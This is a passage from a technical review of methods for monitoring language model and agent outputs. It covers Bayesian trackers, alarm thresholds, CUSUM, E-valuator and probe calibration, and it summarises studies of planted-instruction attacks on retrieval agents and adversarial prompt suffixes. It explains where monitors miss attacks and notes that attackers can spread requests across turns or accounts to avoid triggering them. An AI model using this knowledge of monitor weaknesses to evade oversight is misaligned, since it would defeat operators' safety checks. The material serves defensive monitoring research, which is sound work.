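| RIMO-N, Qwen3 14B | 44% | −0.065 | +0.045 | +0.074 | −0.133 |
| AIME 2025, DeepSeek 14B | 52% | −0.107 | −0.004 | −0.029 | −0.182 |
| MATH-500 level 5, Qwen3 14B | 47% | −0.024 | −0.021 | −0.023 | −0.123 |

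The plain-score filter improved the Brier score in all nine main settings, including three easier levels of MATH-500, but ranked solutions better than the best simple monitor in only one. On AIME it had the largest Brier improvement and the worst ranking. A likely reason is that filtering a single score, like averaging it, adds up recent evidence and lets old evidence fade, so the two methods tend to put solutions in a similar order.

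The improvements in Brier score probably reflect calibration more than tracking. The filter learns from labeled data how often each score goes with failure, whereas the moving average it is compared with seems to be uncalibrated, since the paper lists a calibrated version separately. A fairer comparison is with the latest score alone, converted to a probability using the same labeled data. The filter's Brier score was clearly better than this baseline's in two of the settings with reported intervals, by 0.074 and 0.061, but Song and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison limits their claim in several others. A calibration curve without any filter may therefore provide much of the benefit.

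They also tested the beliefs partway through solutions. In each of three settings, they took 120 unfinished solutions, had the model complete each one four times, and compared the belief with the share of completions that were correct. The belief had a lower Brier score than the raw score in all three settings, but the raw score is easy to beat. For RIMO-N with the DeepSeek model, 33% of the completions were correct, so a constant forecast of 33% would have scored at most 0.222, which is better than the belief's 0.247. In the other two settings the belief scored 0.215 and 0.219, which may or may not beat a constant forecast. The correlation between belief and success was weak in all three settings, ranging from −0.11 to 0.15.

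### Text markers and a stricter comparison

The largest gain from markers in the table is 0.110, on MATH-500 level 5. This means the filter with text markers correctly ordered about 11 more out of every 100 pairs of one wrong and one right solution than the best simple monitor did.

But the simple monitors were not given the markers, so this gain could come from the marker phrases alone, without Bayesian updating. Song and colleagues therefore trained a logistic classifier on the same material. Its inputs were the latest and average scores, the length so far, the latest marker, how often each marker had appeared and how often the markers changed. When this classifier was added to the comparison, the gain fell to 0.069. The gain was positive in 98% of 50 random splits, which is encouraging, but the splits all reuse the same 536 solutions, so they are not independent.

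The stricter comparison also uses the tracker's best-performing variant, which favors the tracker. On RIMO-N, self-check markers kept a small gain of 0.023 with the DeepSeek model, but when the researchers fixed one variant and compared it directly with the classifier, the tracker was 0.102 behind (95% interval 0.036 to 0.167).

Another comparison isolates the effect of updating by testing the full tracker against a version with the same fitted likelihoods that uses only the last score and marker. On MATH-500 level 5, carrying the belief forward raised AUROC by 0.10 to 0.20, depending on the evidence used, but every interval included zero. On GSM8K it raised AUROC by 0.116, and the interval excluded zero. On RIMO-N, some estimates were positive and others negative. Of the eight comparisons, only the one on GSM8K shows a clear benefit, and the others are too imprecise to rule out a useful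 gain.

On AIME, none of the evidence beat monitors that used the score and the length. The test is small, though, and one comparison has an interval from −0.28 to +0.36, which is compatible with a large difference in either direction. The Qwen3 result on MATH-500 level 5 is more informative. It uses the same level of the same problem set as the best result, and the markers still fell 0.021 short, so difficulty alone cannot explain the shortfall. The use of phrases such as "wait" varies by model. One model may write them when it is stuck and another may write them all the time, so a likelihood fitted to one model's phrases should probably not be used on another's.

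### How early the evidence arrives

The AUROC figures above use the belief at the end of each solution, when an alert can no longer save any work. On MATH-500 level 5, a tracker combining the score with markers had an AUROC of 0.50 after 5% of the solution, 0.59 after 25%, 0.73 after 75% and 0.79 at the end. The raw score's AUROC at the end was 0.50, so the tracker recovered information that the score alone had lost, but most of it came late.

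Song and colleagues also calculated how much computation an operator would save by stopping solutions that look bad. On RIMO-N, the marker-based trackers saved 48 to 55% of the computation spent on wrong solutions, but also stopped 45 to 51% of the right ones. An operator who stopped a random half of all solutions at the first step would do about as well. Song and colleagues present these figures as a description of the trade-off, with no guarantee on errors, and warn against using the scores alone to decide which solutions to stop.

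### Trackers of sessions and agents

Software can check every answer in mathematics. Labels for conversations and agents are harder to get, so the evidence is more limited. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, fit a hidden Markov model to a model's successes and failures over a long session. Singh, Pahuja and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Intent is a Latent Variable*, study an agent's hidden attacker. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose tracking the sources of risk in a whole AI system. Mishra and colleagues' history-based score has the same purpose as these trackers but does not use Bayesian updating.

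| Work | Hidden state | Material | Status of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues | How reliable the model currently is | Benchmark tasks strung together into sessions | Real answers with checked outcomes, constructed sessions, no alerts |
| Singh and colleagues | Whether someone is attacking the agent | 43,774 generated attacks | Constructed data, with the monitor intervening |
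| Banerjee and Raju | Risk from data, hardware and model | An illustrative example | Illustration and theorems |
| Mishra and colleagues | Whether the session violates a policy | Generated eight-turn sessions and 972 three-turn chats | Labeled sessions, mostly constructed |

### Whether bad states last

Carrying a belief from turn to turn helps only if the hidden state persists. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 long series of reading questions and, in separate conversations, programming tasks. All earlier tasks and answers stayed in the context. They then tested whether a statistical model with several hidden states predicted the successes and failures in the last 30% of each session better than one with constant reliability.

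Among the practical options, three states best fitted Claude's results on reading questions, with success rates of 95%, 66% and 16%. The worst state lasted about 16 tasks on average, which suggests that Claude sometimes performs poorly for many tasks in a row.

The support for the three-state model is very weak. In one case, it gave the held-out results only 1.24 times the probability that the constant model gave them. That likelihood ratio comes from an entire test segment, whereas a single flag from the invented classifier in the earlier examples has a ratio of 16. For GPT-5.2 on programming, the ratio was 1.31. In the remaining two cases, the constant model predicted better, by a factor of about 4.5 for Claude on programming.

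Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues emphasize instead that the hidden-state model gives wider intervals for reliability, which they take as a sign that models assuming independence are overconfident. Their own checks cast doubt on that interpretation. When they shuffled Claude's results on the reading questions into random order, which should erase any lasting state, the interval widened slightly, from 0.218 to 0.228, instead of narrowing. On artificial data with no dependence between tasks, the hidden-state model's interval was 0.146 wide, nearly six times the width of the simpler model's. The extra width seems to come mainly from having more quantities to estimate. The hidden-state model does help when states persist, since it predicted much better than the constant model on artificial data with states that lasted ten tasks on average. They acknowledge that their sessions are not direct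 evidence about context building up in real use.

In that study, software or an answer key graded each task, so the failures in a run were real. A chat monitor usually has only a classifier's flags, and runs of flags are harder to interpret. The invented classifier described earlier flags 23% of turns in harmless medical chats, 3% in other harmless chats and 5% overall. After one flag, the chance that the next turn is also flagged is 12%, or 2.4 times the usual rate, even though every conversation in the example is harmless.

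Now suppose that 0.8% of conversations are harmful from start to finish, and that a classifier flags 80% of harmful turns and 5% of harmless ones, with independent errors. A flag then also makes another flag 2.4 times as likely as usual. The filter should add up the flags in this case, but learn to give repeated flags little weight in the medical one. An operator cannot tell which case applies by counting how often flags follow flags.

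Comparing flags across longer gaps helps a little. If a flag at turn 3 raises the chance of a flag at turn 4 much more than at turn 20, something in the conversation is changing, but it could be either the topic or a harmful plan. A better test uses labels from people who judge each turn without seeing the classifier's output. If flags still cluster among the turns these people label harmless, the classifier's errors are correlated. If the human labels also come in runs, the underlying state persists across turns. An easier but partial check is to score each turn without the earlier transcript. This removes repeated flags caused by rereading old text, but not those caused by a continuing topic.

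### A trust agent with a written belief

Singh and colleagues treat hostile intent as the hidden state of an agent that retrieves documents and images and calls tools before it answers. An attacker can plant instructions in any of these. A separate model, GPT-4o, checks the user's request, the agent's next action, the retrieved documents, the tool results and the final answer. At each check, it reads the new item with its summary of anything suspicious so far, updates the summary, and approves, cleans up or blocks the item.

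The researchers derive this design from Bayesian updating, but the summary is prose and nobody computes a posterior. The summary might well capture connections that a single number would lose, but it contains no likelihoods to inspect and no probability to compare with outcomes. As it stands, neither a Brier score nor a cost-based threshold can be applied to it.

Singh and colleagues tested tracking on attacks planted in retrieved text. Without protection, 76.5% of the attacks succeeded. With all five checks but no memory between them, 56.7% succeeded, and adding memory reduced this to 30.3%. With memory but only a check of the final answer, 43.9% succeeded. They did not test a single final check without memory. Instead, they inferred a rate of 56.7% from a theorem that extra checks add nothing if a memoryless filter always gives the same verdict on the same attack. Their claim that memory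 and extra checks strengthen each other depends on that inferred figure. The paper's main results also give a 15.7% success rate against the full system for the same type of attack and the same unprotected rate, so the two experiments must have differed in some way.

A drop of 26 percentage points from adding memory is still large. But every case in this benchmark is an attack, so a monitor that raised its estimate of the risk at each check without good reason would also look better on it. Such a monitor would be double counting, because several views of one poisoned document are nearly identical. There is some evidence against this explanation. The monitor blocked about as often with memory (42 times) as without it (45), and the relevance of answers to 3,610 ordinary questions stayed at 0.93. But those were trivia questions, which rarely look suspicious, and relevance does not measure the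 false-alarm rate. A collection of odd but innocent requests would be a much better test.

Memory cannot help when the evidence is the same in both states. Attacks that trick the agent into choosing the wrong tool still succeeded 63.5% of the time, down from 82.1%. The researchers explain that these attacks closely resemble legitimate reasoning, and they recommend fixed rules about which tools an agent may call. The monitor also increased the average response time from 2.6 to 8.6 seconds.

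### Surprise and belief

CENTRY separates two quantities that monitors often mix. It predicts the next exchange between an AI system and its surroundings, and calculates a surprise from what actually happens:

> surprise = −log (probability that the monitor had given to the observed exchange)

The monitor also keeps a belief about three slowly changing risks, from the system's data, hardware and model. High surprise can mark an exchange for investigation, but interventions such as restricting a dataset or switching to a safer model are based on the beliefs. Banerjee and Raju explain that an unexpected exchange may be harmless and a harmful one may be entirely expected.

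In the five-turn example from the section on updating, the monitor's belief in harm was close to zero before turn 2. It gave a flag a probability of 5.9%, so the flag had a surprise of 2.8. Before turn 5 the belief was much higher and a flag had a probability of 40%, so that flag had a surprise of only 0.9. Yet the belief was 16% after turn 2 and 93% after turn 5. A monitor that alerted on surprise would have alerted at turn 2 and missed turn 5, when harm was far more likely. Surprise is better suited to finding new kinds of behavior for which nobody has fitted likelihoods.

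Banerjee and Raju prove guarantees under stated assumptions and give an illustrative example, so it remains unclear how well CENTRY would detect risks in real traffic. Separating the three risks may be the hardest part. Banerjee and Raju note that behavior alone may not reveal which component is responsible. They propose training the system on records of past incidents whose causes have been investigated, which requires that such records exist.

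### A score with hand-set weights

Mishra and colleagues combine three signals about a conversation, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

> score = 0.35 × drift + 0.45 × disclosure + 0.20 × compliance

Drift measures how far the conversation has moved from its opening purpose. Disclosure measures how much the assistant has revealed about each person or organization, weighted by sensitivity. Compliance rises when the assistant refuses less often over the last few turns. A score of 0.45 triggers a warning by default, but it does not mean a 45% chance of harm.

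The disclosure signal is designed for chats like the one about the woman's workplace. It squares the share of six personal attributes, including employer, location and schedule, that have been revealed, so three out of six count as 25% and five as 69%. Squaring gives more weight to the last few details, which are assumed to matter most.

The combined score performed badly on the researchers' own generated benchmarks, in which every session has eight turns and every harmful session is paired with a harmless one on the same topic. Its AUROC was about 0.60 on the first version and 0.52, barely better than chance, on a later version with reworded text and more types of attack. GPT-4o-mini reached almost 1.0 after reading the whole transcript, so the harmful and harmless sessions were easy to tell apart.

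The weights were a large part of the problem. The best combination found by searching on labeled sessions reached 0.78, with 95% of the weight on compliance and none on drift. A Bayesian monitor would weight signals through their likelihood ratios, since a signal that is equally common in good and bad sessions has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the estimate. An ordinary trained classifier would also learn weights from the data, so this result supports fitting weights to data more than it supports Bayes' rule. Each signal also needs to be checked individually. The keyword rule behind the compliance signal agreed with Llama Guard on only 11.5% of 200 test turns. In one group of harmless twins, questions about Marie Curie and other historical figures could raise the disclosure signal above its level in the harmful sessions.

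The researchers now recommend a small recurrent network that learns how to combine the signals over time. Trained only on generated sessions, it reached 0.919 on chats with human-written attacks. Qwen3Guard, a general safety classifier without a separate tracker, reached 0.997, and Llama Guard reached 0.695. So a tracker may add little to a good classifier that reads the conversation, at least over three turns. The harmful and harmless chats came from different collections, which may have made them easier to separate by style. Mishra and colleagues found an extreme case in the collection that supplied the attacks, where every gradual attack has three user turns and every comparison session has one. A program that only counts turns gets an AUROC of 1 on that collection.

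### What a replay leaves out

Replaying recorded outputs lets researchers compare monitors on identical material and count missed detections, which they cannot do in a live service for conversations that nobody reviews. However, the share of bad cases in the recordings is artificial, which affects the Brier score but not AUROC. If 1% of conversations are bad, a monitor that always assigns a 1% probability has a Brier score of 0.0099. Lower scores are better and the minimum is zero, so an improvement of 0.156 is impossible from any sensible starting point.

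In a replay, the monitor's alerts cannot change what happens next. This matters little if an alert ends the output, because the monitor would have received only the recording up to that point, and the rest shows whether stopping was right. If the alert does anything else, the rest of the recording shows only what happened without it. Suppose the monitor in the chat about the woman alerts at the third question and the assistant asks what the user is planning. An old friend might explain the surprise party, while a stranger might lie, leave or start a new chat. The recording contains none of these replies, so it cannot show whether asking would have helped.

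The extra endings that Song and colleagues generated show several ways one unfinished solution could continue, but only without an intervention. Singh and colleagues let their monitor act, which makes it hard to tell why an attack failed. The monitor may have detected it, or rewriting the document may have happened to remove the planted instruction. Running the same attacks with the monitor's decisions logged but not carried out would measure detection separately from the effect of rewriting.

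Earlier safeguards also affect the recordings. If a service used to end suspicious conversations at turn 4, its logs contain no fifth turn for them, and a monitor that needs five turns to reach its alert threshold will seem to miss them. The logs also record how people behaved under the old safeguards. Once a new monitor is running, attackers can learn what triggers it and spread their questions over more turns or more accounts.

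## Comparisons of alarm rules on false alarms, detections and delay

Song and colleagues kept the updating rule fixed and varied the evidence. Other researchers gave the same scores to several alarm rules and compared the alerts. In most of these tests, the quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of rule. Combining scores over time helped mainly when each score was weak or described only one token.

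Comparing alarm rules is fair only if they raise about the same number of false alarms, because any monitor can detect more and alert sooner by alerting more often. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard model that checks an answer after each sentence and stops it once the estimated probability of harm reaches 50%. The guard stopped 95% of harmful answers before they finished, typically after 7% of the text, but it also interrupted 28.5% of benign answers. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, that means about 300 false alarms for every correct one. Almost all of the guard's scores are near 0 or 1, so moving the threshold would do little to reduce false alarms.

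### E-valuator's tests on agents

Sadhuka and colleagues built E-valuator to predict, while an agent is still working, whether its task will fail. A verifier scores the work after each action. A separate logistic regression for each step estimates the chance of failure from all the scores so far, and dividing out the base rate gives a likelihood ratio. The researchers train the regressions on half of the labeled tasks and use the other half to set the alert threshold.

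E-valuator has a separate classifier for each step, so it can use information that a fixed threshold on the latest score does not. The same score can mean different things early and late in a task, and the number of steps can also be evidence. The classifier for step 8 is trained only on tasks that lasted at least eight steps, so if failing tasks tend to run longer, reaching step 8 raises the likelihood ratio.

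The tests covered six sets of mathematics problems and general questions. Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote down a probability of success after each tool call by two agents, Aviary and OctoTools. A process-reward model rated each step of Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning. These verifiers were weak, with AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.70. Sadhuka and colleagues calibrated on 20% of the tasks and tested on the rest, and repeated this for 50 random splits.

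The table shows results for HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The limit on false alarms is 40%, which is so high that few operators would accept it.

| Alarm rule | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alert if the verifier's stated chance of success falls below 40% | 60% | 84% |
| Calibrated threshold on the verifier's latest score | 12% | 36% |
| Likelihood ratio with the 1 ÷ α threshold | 41% | 84% |
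| Likelihood ratio with a calibrated threshold (E-valuator) | 31% | 78% |

The rule in the top row treats a 40% chance of success as a 40% false-alarm rate. These differ even when the verifier's probabilities are perfectly accurate. Sadhuka and colleagues show this with an invented case in which 99% of tasks have a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% have a 50% chance. A rule that alerts whenever the chance of success is below 1% then flags about half of all successful tasks.

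The 1 ÷ α rule uses the e-process threshold discussed earlier under false-alarm limits. At the last step, the researchers multiply this threshold by a random number between 0 and 1, which catches more failures without weakening the guarantee. But the guarantee requires the true likelihood ratio, and the researchers used estimates. The rule exceeded its false-alarm limit on four of the six datasets, though by only one percentage point on HotpotQA.

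The most informative comparison is between the two calibrated thresholds. E-valuator's detected 78% of failures and the threshold on the latest score detected 36%, but the latter used much less of its false-alarm allowance. This is probably because Haiku's scores tend to be round numbers, so many tasks share the same lowest score and the threshold has to flag all of them or none. The top two rows of the table are both fixed thresholds on the same scores, which allows a rough correction. Choosing between them at random for each task, in proportions that give a 31% false-alarm rate, would detect 55% of failures. This reduces E-valuator's advantage from 42 percentage points to about 23, which is still large.

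E-valuator was usually faster too, except on AIME. With a 30% limit on MATH, a set of competition problems, it flagged wrong solutions after 5.5 steps on average, while every other rule took at least 6.8. On HotpotQA with a 40% limit, it took 3.2 steps and the calibrated threshold on the latest score took 4.3. Many of the alerts on MATH came right after the first step, when there were no earlier scores to combine, so some of the advantage there must come from how E-valuator uses a single score.

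Stopping the flagged solutions saved little computation on MATH. The agent used 84% of the original tokens and solved 49% of the problems instead of 57%, so it kept 86% of its correct answers. Abandoning a random 16% of the problems at the start would save about as many tokens and keep 84% of the correct answers. At best, across all datasets, the agent kept 90% of its accuracy with 80% of the tokens. The rules based on the latest score did worse than random abandonment on MATH, because they needed over 98% of the tokens to reach comparable accuracy.

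On MATH, E-valuator stayed within its false-alarm limits with only 100 labeled solutions, although the results varied more between splits. Replacing its logistic regression classifier with a support vector machine made little difference.

### A single threshold against E-valuator

Schirmer and colleagues tested whether an operator needs the likelihood ratio by comparing four rules on the same scores and calibration data. Two rules applied a single threshold to the latest score, one set by conformal risk control and the other by an upper confidence bound. The other two were E-valuator with a calibrated threshold and E-valuator with the 1 ÷ α threshold. On MATH, they monitored Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. A process-reward model scored each step.

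The upper confidence bound and the calibrated version of E-valuator detected similar shares of wrong solutions, so the likelihood ratio added little here. Conformal risk control, which has the weaker guarantee, detected more than the upper confidence bound. The 1 ÷ α version detected the most when the limit was strict, but on Mistral it exceeded the limits of 5% and 10%.

Mistral's high failure rate may explain why the limit failed there and not on Claude. A 5% limit requires a likelihood ratio of 20. Since 74% of Mistral's solutions are wrong, the ratio reaches 20 only when the classifier's estimated probability of a wrong answer reaches 98.3%. For Claude, 69% is enough. Classifier errors change the ratio much more when the probability is near 100%. If the true probability is 96% instead of 98.3%, the true ratio is 8.4 instead of 20. A calibrated threshold avoids this problem.

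The single thresholds flagged wrong solutions after about half of the steps, and both versions of E-valuator flagged them much later. This seems to contradict Sadhuka and colleagues, who found E-valuator faster than a single threshold on most datasets. Part of the difference may come from how the studies measure delay. Schirmer and colleagues average delay over detected failures only, which penalizes a rule for catching difficult cases late instead of missing them. Suppose one rule catches 60 wrong solutions halfway through, and another catches the same 60 at the same point plus 20 more after 90% of the steps. The second rule looks slower, with an average delay of 60% instead of 50%, although it never alerts later than the first.

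This cannot be the whole explanation, because the upper confidence bound and the calibrated version of E-valuator detected similar shares. The quality of the verifier may matter more. The process-reward model that Sadhuka and colleagues used on MATH had an AUROC of 0.69, so a single low score was weak evidence and combining several helped. The one that Schirmer and colleagues used was probably much better, because monitors using it could detect over 90% of Mistral's wrong solutions at a false-alarm rate of about 30%. When one low score is already strong evidence, waiting for confirmation only delays the alarm. This is a guess, because the two studies also monitored different models.

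Schirmer and colleagues ran the same comparison on two datasets of harmful content. FineHarm contains single exchanges, which they scored with a classifier trained on that dataset. In Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, people try over several turns to get harmful replies from a model, and Llama Guard scored each conversation after every turn. All four rules stayed within their false-alarm limits on both datasets, and the single thresholds again alerted earlier. The single thresholds also had the highest detection rate on FineHarm. The calibrated version of E-valuator had the highest rate on the red-teaming conversations, but it was still below 80%, so a more elaborate rule only partly compensated for an unsuitable score.

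Detection also depends heavily on the score. In the test with token probabilities described earlier, the score was the log-probability of the least likely token in each step, and detection on Mistral's solutions fell from over 90% to about half. Detection dropped substantially under all four rules, so changing the rule did not recover the loss. Random alerts at the same 30% false-alarm rate would catch 30% of wrong solutions, which means the monitor lost about two thirds of its advantage over chance.

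On MATH, a single threshold calibrated on wrong solutions kept missed detections within their limit. When that limit was strict, the threshold raised many false alarms, more for Claude than for Mistral. Schirmer and colleagues link the difference to Claude's larger number of correct solutions. That explanation is doubtful, because the false-alarm rate is already calculated as a share of correct solutions. Claude's few wrong solutions probably look more like correct ones, so the monitor has to flag more correct solutions to catch them.

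Sadhuka and colleagues suggest that E-valuator could also limit missed detections by swapping the roles of successful and failing tasks. The test would then clear a task once enough evidence of success had accumulated. It could flag the remaining tasks only when they ended, so it would give no early warning.

### Why the latest score can be enough

A single threshold most likely does so well because the verifier rereads all the text so far at each step. If its score is exactly the probability that the solution will be wrong given that text, earlier scores add no information, because they depend only on text that the latest score already takes into account.

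In that case, a threshold on the likelihood ratio is equivalent to a threshold on the latest score, and both rules would alert at the same moments. If 20% of solutions are wrong and the verifier gives a solution a 60% chance of being wrong, the odds that it is wrong are 1.5. The odds for an average solution are 0.25, so the likelihood ratio is 6. It is 6 for every solution with a score of 60%, whether the score rose steadily or jumped at the last step. Multiplying the likelihood ratios from successive scores would only count the same evidence more than once.

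Real verifiers are less accurate than this. If a score fluctuates at random, averaging several scores removes some of the noise. If a verifier is too pessimistic about early steps, a rule that uses the step number can correct for it. A verifier may also have been trained to predict something other than what the labels measure. For example, the labels in the red-teaming data record how successful each attack was, while Llama Guard classifies text as safe or unsafe. Earlier turns can then contain evidence that the latest score leaves out, which is consistent with E-valuator's higher detection on that dataset.

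Li and Xue (2026), in *Hidden-State Probes as a Practical Recipe for Streaming Moderation of LLM Outputs*, compared simpler ways of combining scores. Their probe estimates at every token whether a response is becoming unsafe, using activations that the model computes from all the preceding text. With the same probe, they judged each response by its highest token score, the mean of its three highest, or the highest among its last 20 tokens. The three rules differed by less than 0.005 in F1, a measure that combines precision and detection rate and equals 1 when both are perfect. The 90th percentile of the token scores worked badly on long responses, because a short unsafe passage may make up less than a tenth of the tokens.

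Li and Xue also recorded scores as the model generated each response, then replayed those scores through about 20,000 combinations of rules and settings. They kept the best combination for each dataset, so its F1 is probably somewhat optimistic. In the replay, running the probe on every second token changed F1 by at most one percentage point. When the probe ran only on every hundredth token, the monitor detected 19 to 27% of unsafe responses, because many unsafe passages began and ended between checks.

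### Scores that describe one token

If this explanation is right, accumulation should help more when a score describes only the current token. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) studied such a case in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*. Their monitor checks the user's prompt, rather than the model's output, for adversarial suffixes. These are strings that an attacker adds to a request, optimized by a search algorithm to break the model's safety training. Some read like ordinary text, so filters that look for improbable wording often miss them.

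The score is the model's uncertainty about the next token as it reads the prompt. It depends on the earlier text, but it doesn't estimate whether the prompt contains an attack, so it doesn't accumulate evidence of one. The monitor uses CUSUM to add up how far the uncertainty is above its usual level in the operator's fixed instructions to the model.

On LLaMA-2-7B, replacing a threshold on single tokens with CUSUM raised F1 from 0.70 to 0.82. The same change raised F1 from 0.73 to 0.87 when the score was the improbability of each token the user wrote. Averaging that second score over blocks of 15 tokens gave an F1 of only 0.74, so the gain did not come from smoothing alone. In prompts with a suffix, every alert at the chosen threshold came inside the suffix.

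The advantage was smaller in the main comparison across six models, where the uncertainty-based CUSUM beat the best single-token or block rule by 0.001 to 0.08. Prompt length may also explain part of the advantage, because the suffix makes attacks longer and ordinary fluctuations produce higher peaks in a sum over more tokens. The researchers matched harmless prompts to attacks by how predictable the text was, which does not control for length. They acknowledge that their score is not a log-likelihood ratio, so the usual guarantees for CUSUM do not apply.

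### How soon a monitor can detect a hallucination

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) compares detectors by how many tokens pass between the start of a hallucination and the alert. It uses 2,700 answers from RAGTruth, which models wrote from supplied documents and in which people marked every unsupported passage. Of these answers, 943 contain hallucinations. In the two-state filter's terms, the onset rate is about 0.44% per token and the recovery rate is 9.3% per token, so the average hallucinated passage lasts about 11 tokens.

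Each token has 33 measurements, including the model's own log-probabilities and whether the text follows from the source. Itkin estimated that together these measurements provide 3.5 units of evidence per hallucinated token, on the log scale used earlier. By Lorden's bound, a monitor that raises one false alarm per 100 clean tokens needs at least about 1.3 tokens on average to detect a hallucination. The table compares four detectors at that false-alarm rate.

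| Detector | Average delay when it caught the onset | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, one token at a time | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Tree-based classifier, one token at a time | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network with a threshold | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

Even the fastest detector typically alerts at about the point where an average hallucinated passage ends, and it misses most onsets. Itkin therefore also calculates the average delay with each missed onset counted as a delay lasting until the end of the answer, and gets 56 to 66 tokens. In his abstract, he reports that every detector catches less than a third of onsets, but in his detailed results the tree-based classifier catches 40%.

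One false alarm per 100 tokens is also a loose limit. The answers average about 120 tokens, so if false alarms occurred at random, about 70% of clean answers would contain at least one. These alarms also make the detectors look less sensitive, because Itkin treats an alert before the onset as a missed onset when he measures delay. This probably explains why the recurrent network with CUSUM caught 19% of onsets at one false alarm per 50 tokens but 32% at the stricter limit of one per 200.

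### Weak scores or poor accumulation

The recurrent network with CUSUM was 19.3 tokens faster than the linear classifier, and Itkin divides this improvement into three parts. Replacing the linear classifier with the tree-based one, which still scores each token separately, saved 12.9 tokens, about two thirds of the total. Accumulating the tree-based scores with CUSUM saved another 4.5, about a quarter. Replacing the trees with the recurrent network, which also learns from the order of tokens, saved the remaining 1.9, which could be due to chance. When he retrained the detectors from five random starting points, accumulation saved 3.4 tokens on average.

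These savings cover only the onsets that each detector caught. The recurrent network with CUSUM caught 24% and the tree-based classifier 40%, so some of the apparent speed may come from missing onsets that take longer to detect. How much of the savings comes from the score and how much from accumulation is therefore less certain than it appears from the figures. The recurrent network also tests the argument about accumulated evidence, because its score already combines information from earlier tokens. Adding CUSUM to it saved only 1.9 tokens and reduced the share of onsets caught from 30% to 24%.

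To analyze the remaining gap between 1.3 and 11.5 tokens, Itkin measures how much evidence the score provides. For independent scores and a high threshold, Lorden's formula gives the approximate delay if the score's usable evidence per token replaces the divergence. The usable evidence depends on how far the average score rises after an onset relative to its fluctuation in clean text. For the recurrent network it is 0.78 units per token instead of 3.5, which predicts a delay of 5.9 tokens. The weak score thus accounts for a factor of 4.5, and a further factor of about 2 separates this prediction from the measured 11.5 tokens.

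Itkin attributes that factor of 2 to correlated scores and short delays. Neighboring scores in clean text have a correlation of 0.94, so the formula for independent scores predicts too short a delay. The standard correction for correlation predicts 126 tokens, which is far too long, because it assumes that detection takes much longer than the correlation lasts. Here the correlation lasts about 22 tokens and detection takes about half that.

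The 1.3-token floor is uncertain. Itkin's calculation assumes that the 33 measurements are independent and normally distributed. A CUSUM built on the same assumption took about 41 tokens to detect an onset, longer than the linear classifier, so using explicit likelihoods can lengthen the delay when their model is wrong. A method without that assumption gave a similar floor of 1.6 tokens, but both estimates ignore the correlation between successive tokens, and allowing for it would raise the floor. Itkin concludes that the true gap is at least as large as the one he measured, but a higher floor would make the gap smaller.

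Attempts to improve the recurrent network's score mostly failed. Multiplying its log-odds by a constant has no effect, because the threshold changes by the same factor. Recalibrating the score against the labels raised the usable evidence by only 12%. Itkin also had a model answer each question five more times and measured how much the new answers contradicted each sentence. This added information to the measurements, but the retrained detector was no faster.

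By one estimate, accumulating the network's scores better could raise the usable evidence by only about 10%. Most of the loss occurs earlier, when the network reduces 33 measurements to one number. Hallucinated tokens differ from clean ones more in how widely the measurements vary than in their averages, and a sum of scores responds mainly to a change in the average. A CUSUM designed to detect the change in variation caught 6.5 percentage points more onsets than the tree-based classifier with a similar delay, but only in answers from open-weight models.

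## Whether a preset threshold holds on new data and whether acting on alarms helps

An operator has to set the alert threshold before new data arrive. The threshold can fail because the calibration set has too few good cases, which calls for more labeled cases; because good and bad cases get similar scores, which calls for a better score; or because the new data differ from the old, which calls for recalibration on recent data. Even a threshold that holds on new data is useful only if the response to an alert improves the outcome.

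### An audit of thresholds fixed in advance

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, audited activation probes in four settings. For each one, Gao used calibration data to choose thresholds that should, with 95% confidence, flag at most 5% or 10% of good units. A unit was a whole request or task, however often the monitor checked it. Gao froze the thresholds before scoring the test data. The table shows monitors that combine a probe with evidence from the visible text.

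| What the monitor predicts | Good units for calibration | AUROC | 5% setting: detection / false alarms | 10% setting: detection / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a user's input is high-stakes | 69 | 0.957 | 64% / 0.7% | 74% / 2.3% |
| Whether a model will refuse a request | 372 | 0.935 | 72% / 2.4% | 78% / 9.1% |
| Whether an agent will obey a planted instruction | 100 | 0.799 | 3% / 0% | 58% / 20.0% |
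| Whether a web agent will fail its task | 23 | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

Gao had required at least 80% detection at both settings, and no monitor reached it. The probes were still useful. On high-stakes inputs, adding the probe to text features raised detection of bad cases at the 5% setting from 38% to 64%. Gao had seen earlier results from the first two benchmarks, so the two agent tests are stricter.

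### How many good cases a threshold needs

The web-agent monitor had no threshold because its calibration set contained only 23 good units. To find the minimum, suppose the operator sets the threshold at the highest score among n good units. More than 5% of all good units will exceed it only if every one of the n scores happened to fall in the lower 95% of the distribution. If the units are independent, this has a probability of 0.95ⁿ. Keeping that probability to at most 5% requires

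> n ≥ log 0.05 ÷ log 0.95 = 58.4

so the operator needs at least 59 independent good units to certify a 5% limit with 95% confidence. For a limit of α and an accepted chance of failure of δ, the rule is

> n ≥ log δ ÷ log (1 − α)

At 95% confidence, the calibration set needs at least 29 units for a 10% limit, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. These minimums come from the upper-confidence-bound method described earlier, with no flags allowed in the calibration set.

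With 23 units, a threshold set at the highest score has a 31% chance of exceeding a 5% limit and a 9% chance of exceeding a 10% limit. An operator who accepted 90% confidence could therefore have used the monitor with the 10% limit. Gao required 95% confidence, so the monitor never raised an alarm, and its lack of false alarms is not evidence that it works.

A calibration set just above the minimum size gives a very strict threshold. On average, one in n + 1 new good units scores higher than all n good units in the calibration set, so a threshold set from 59 units flags about 1.7% of good units, a third of the 5% limit. The monitor for high-stakes inputs was calibrated on 69 good units, and at the 5% setting it flagged 0.7% of good test inputs. Some of its missed detections therefore come from the small calibration set, since a larger one would have allowed a lower threshold.

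### Good cases with very high scores

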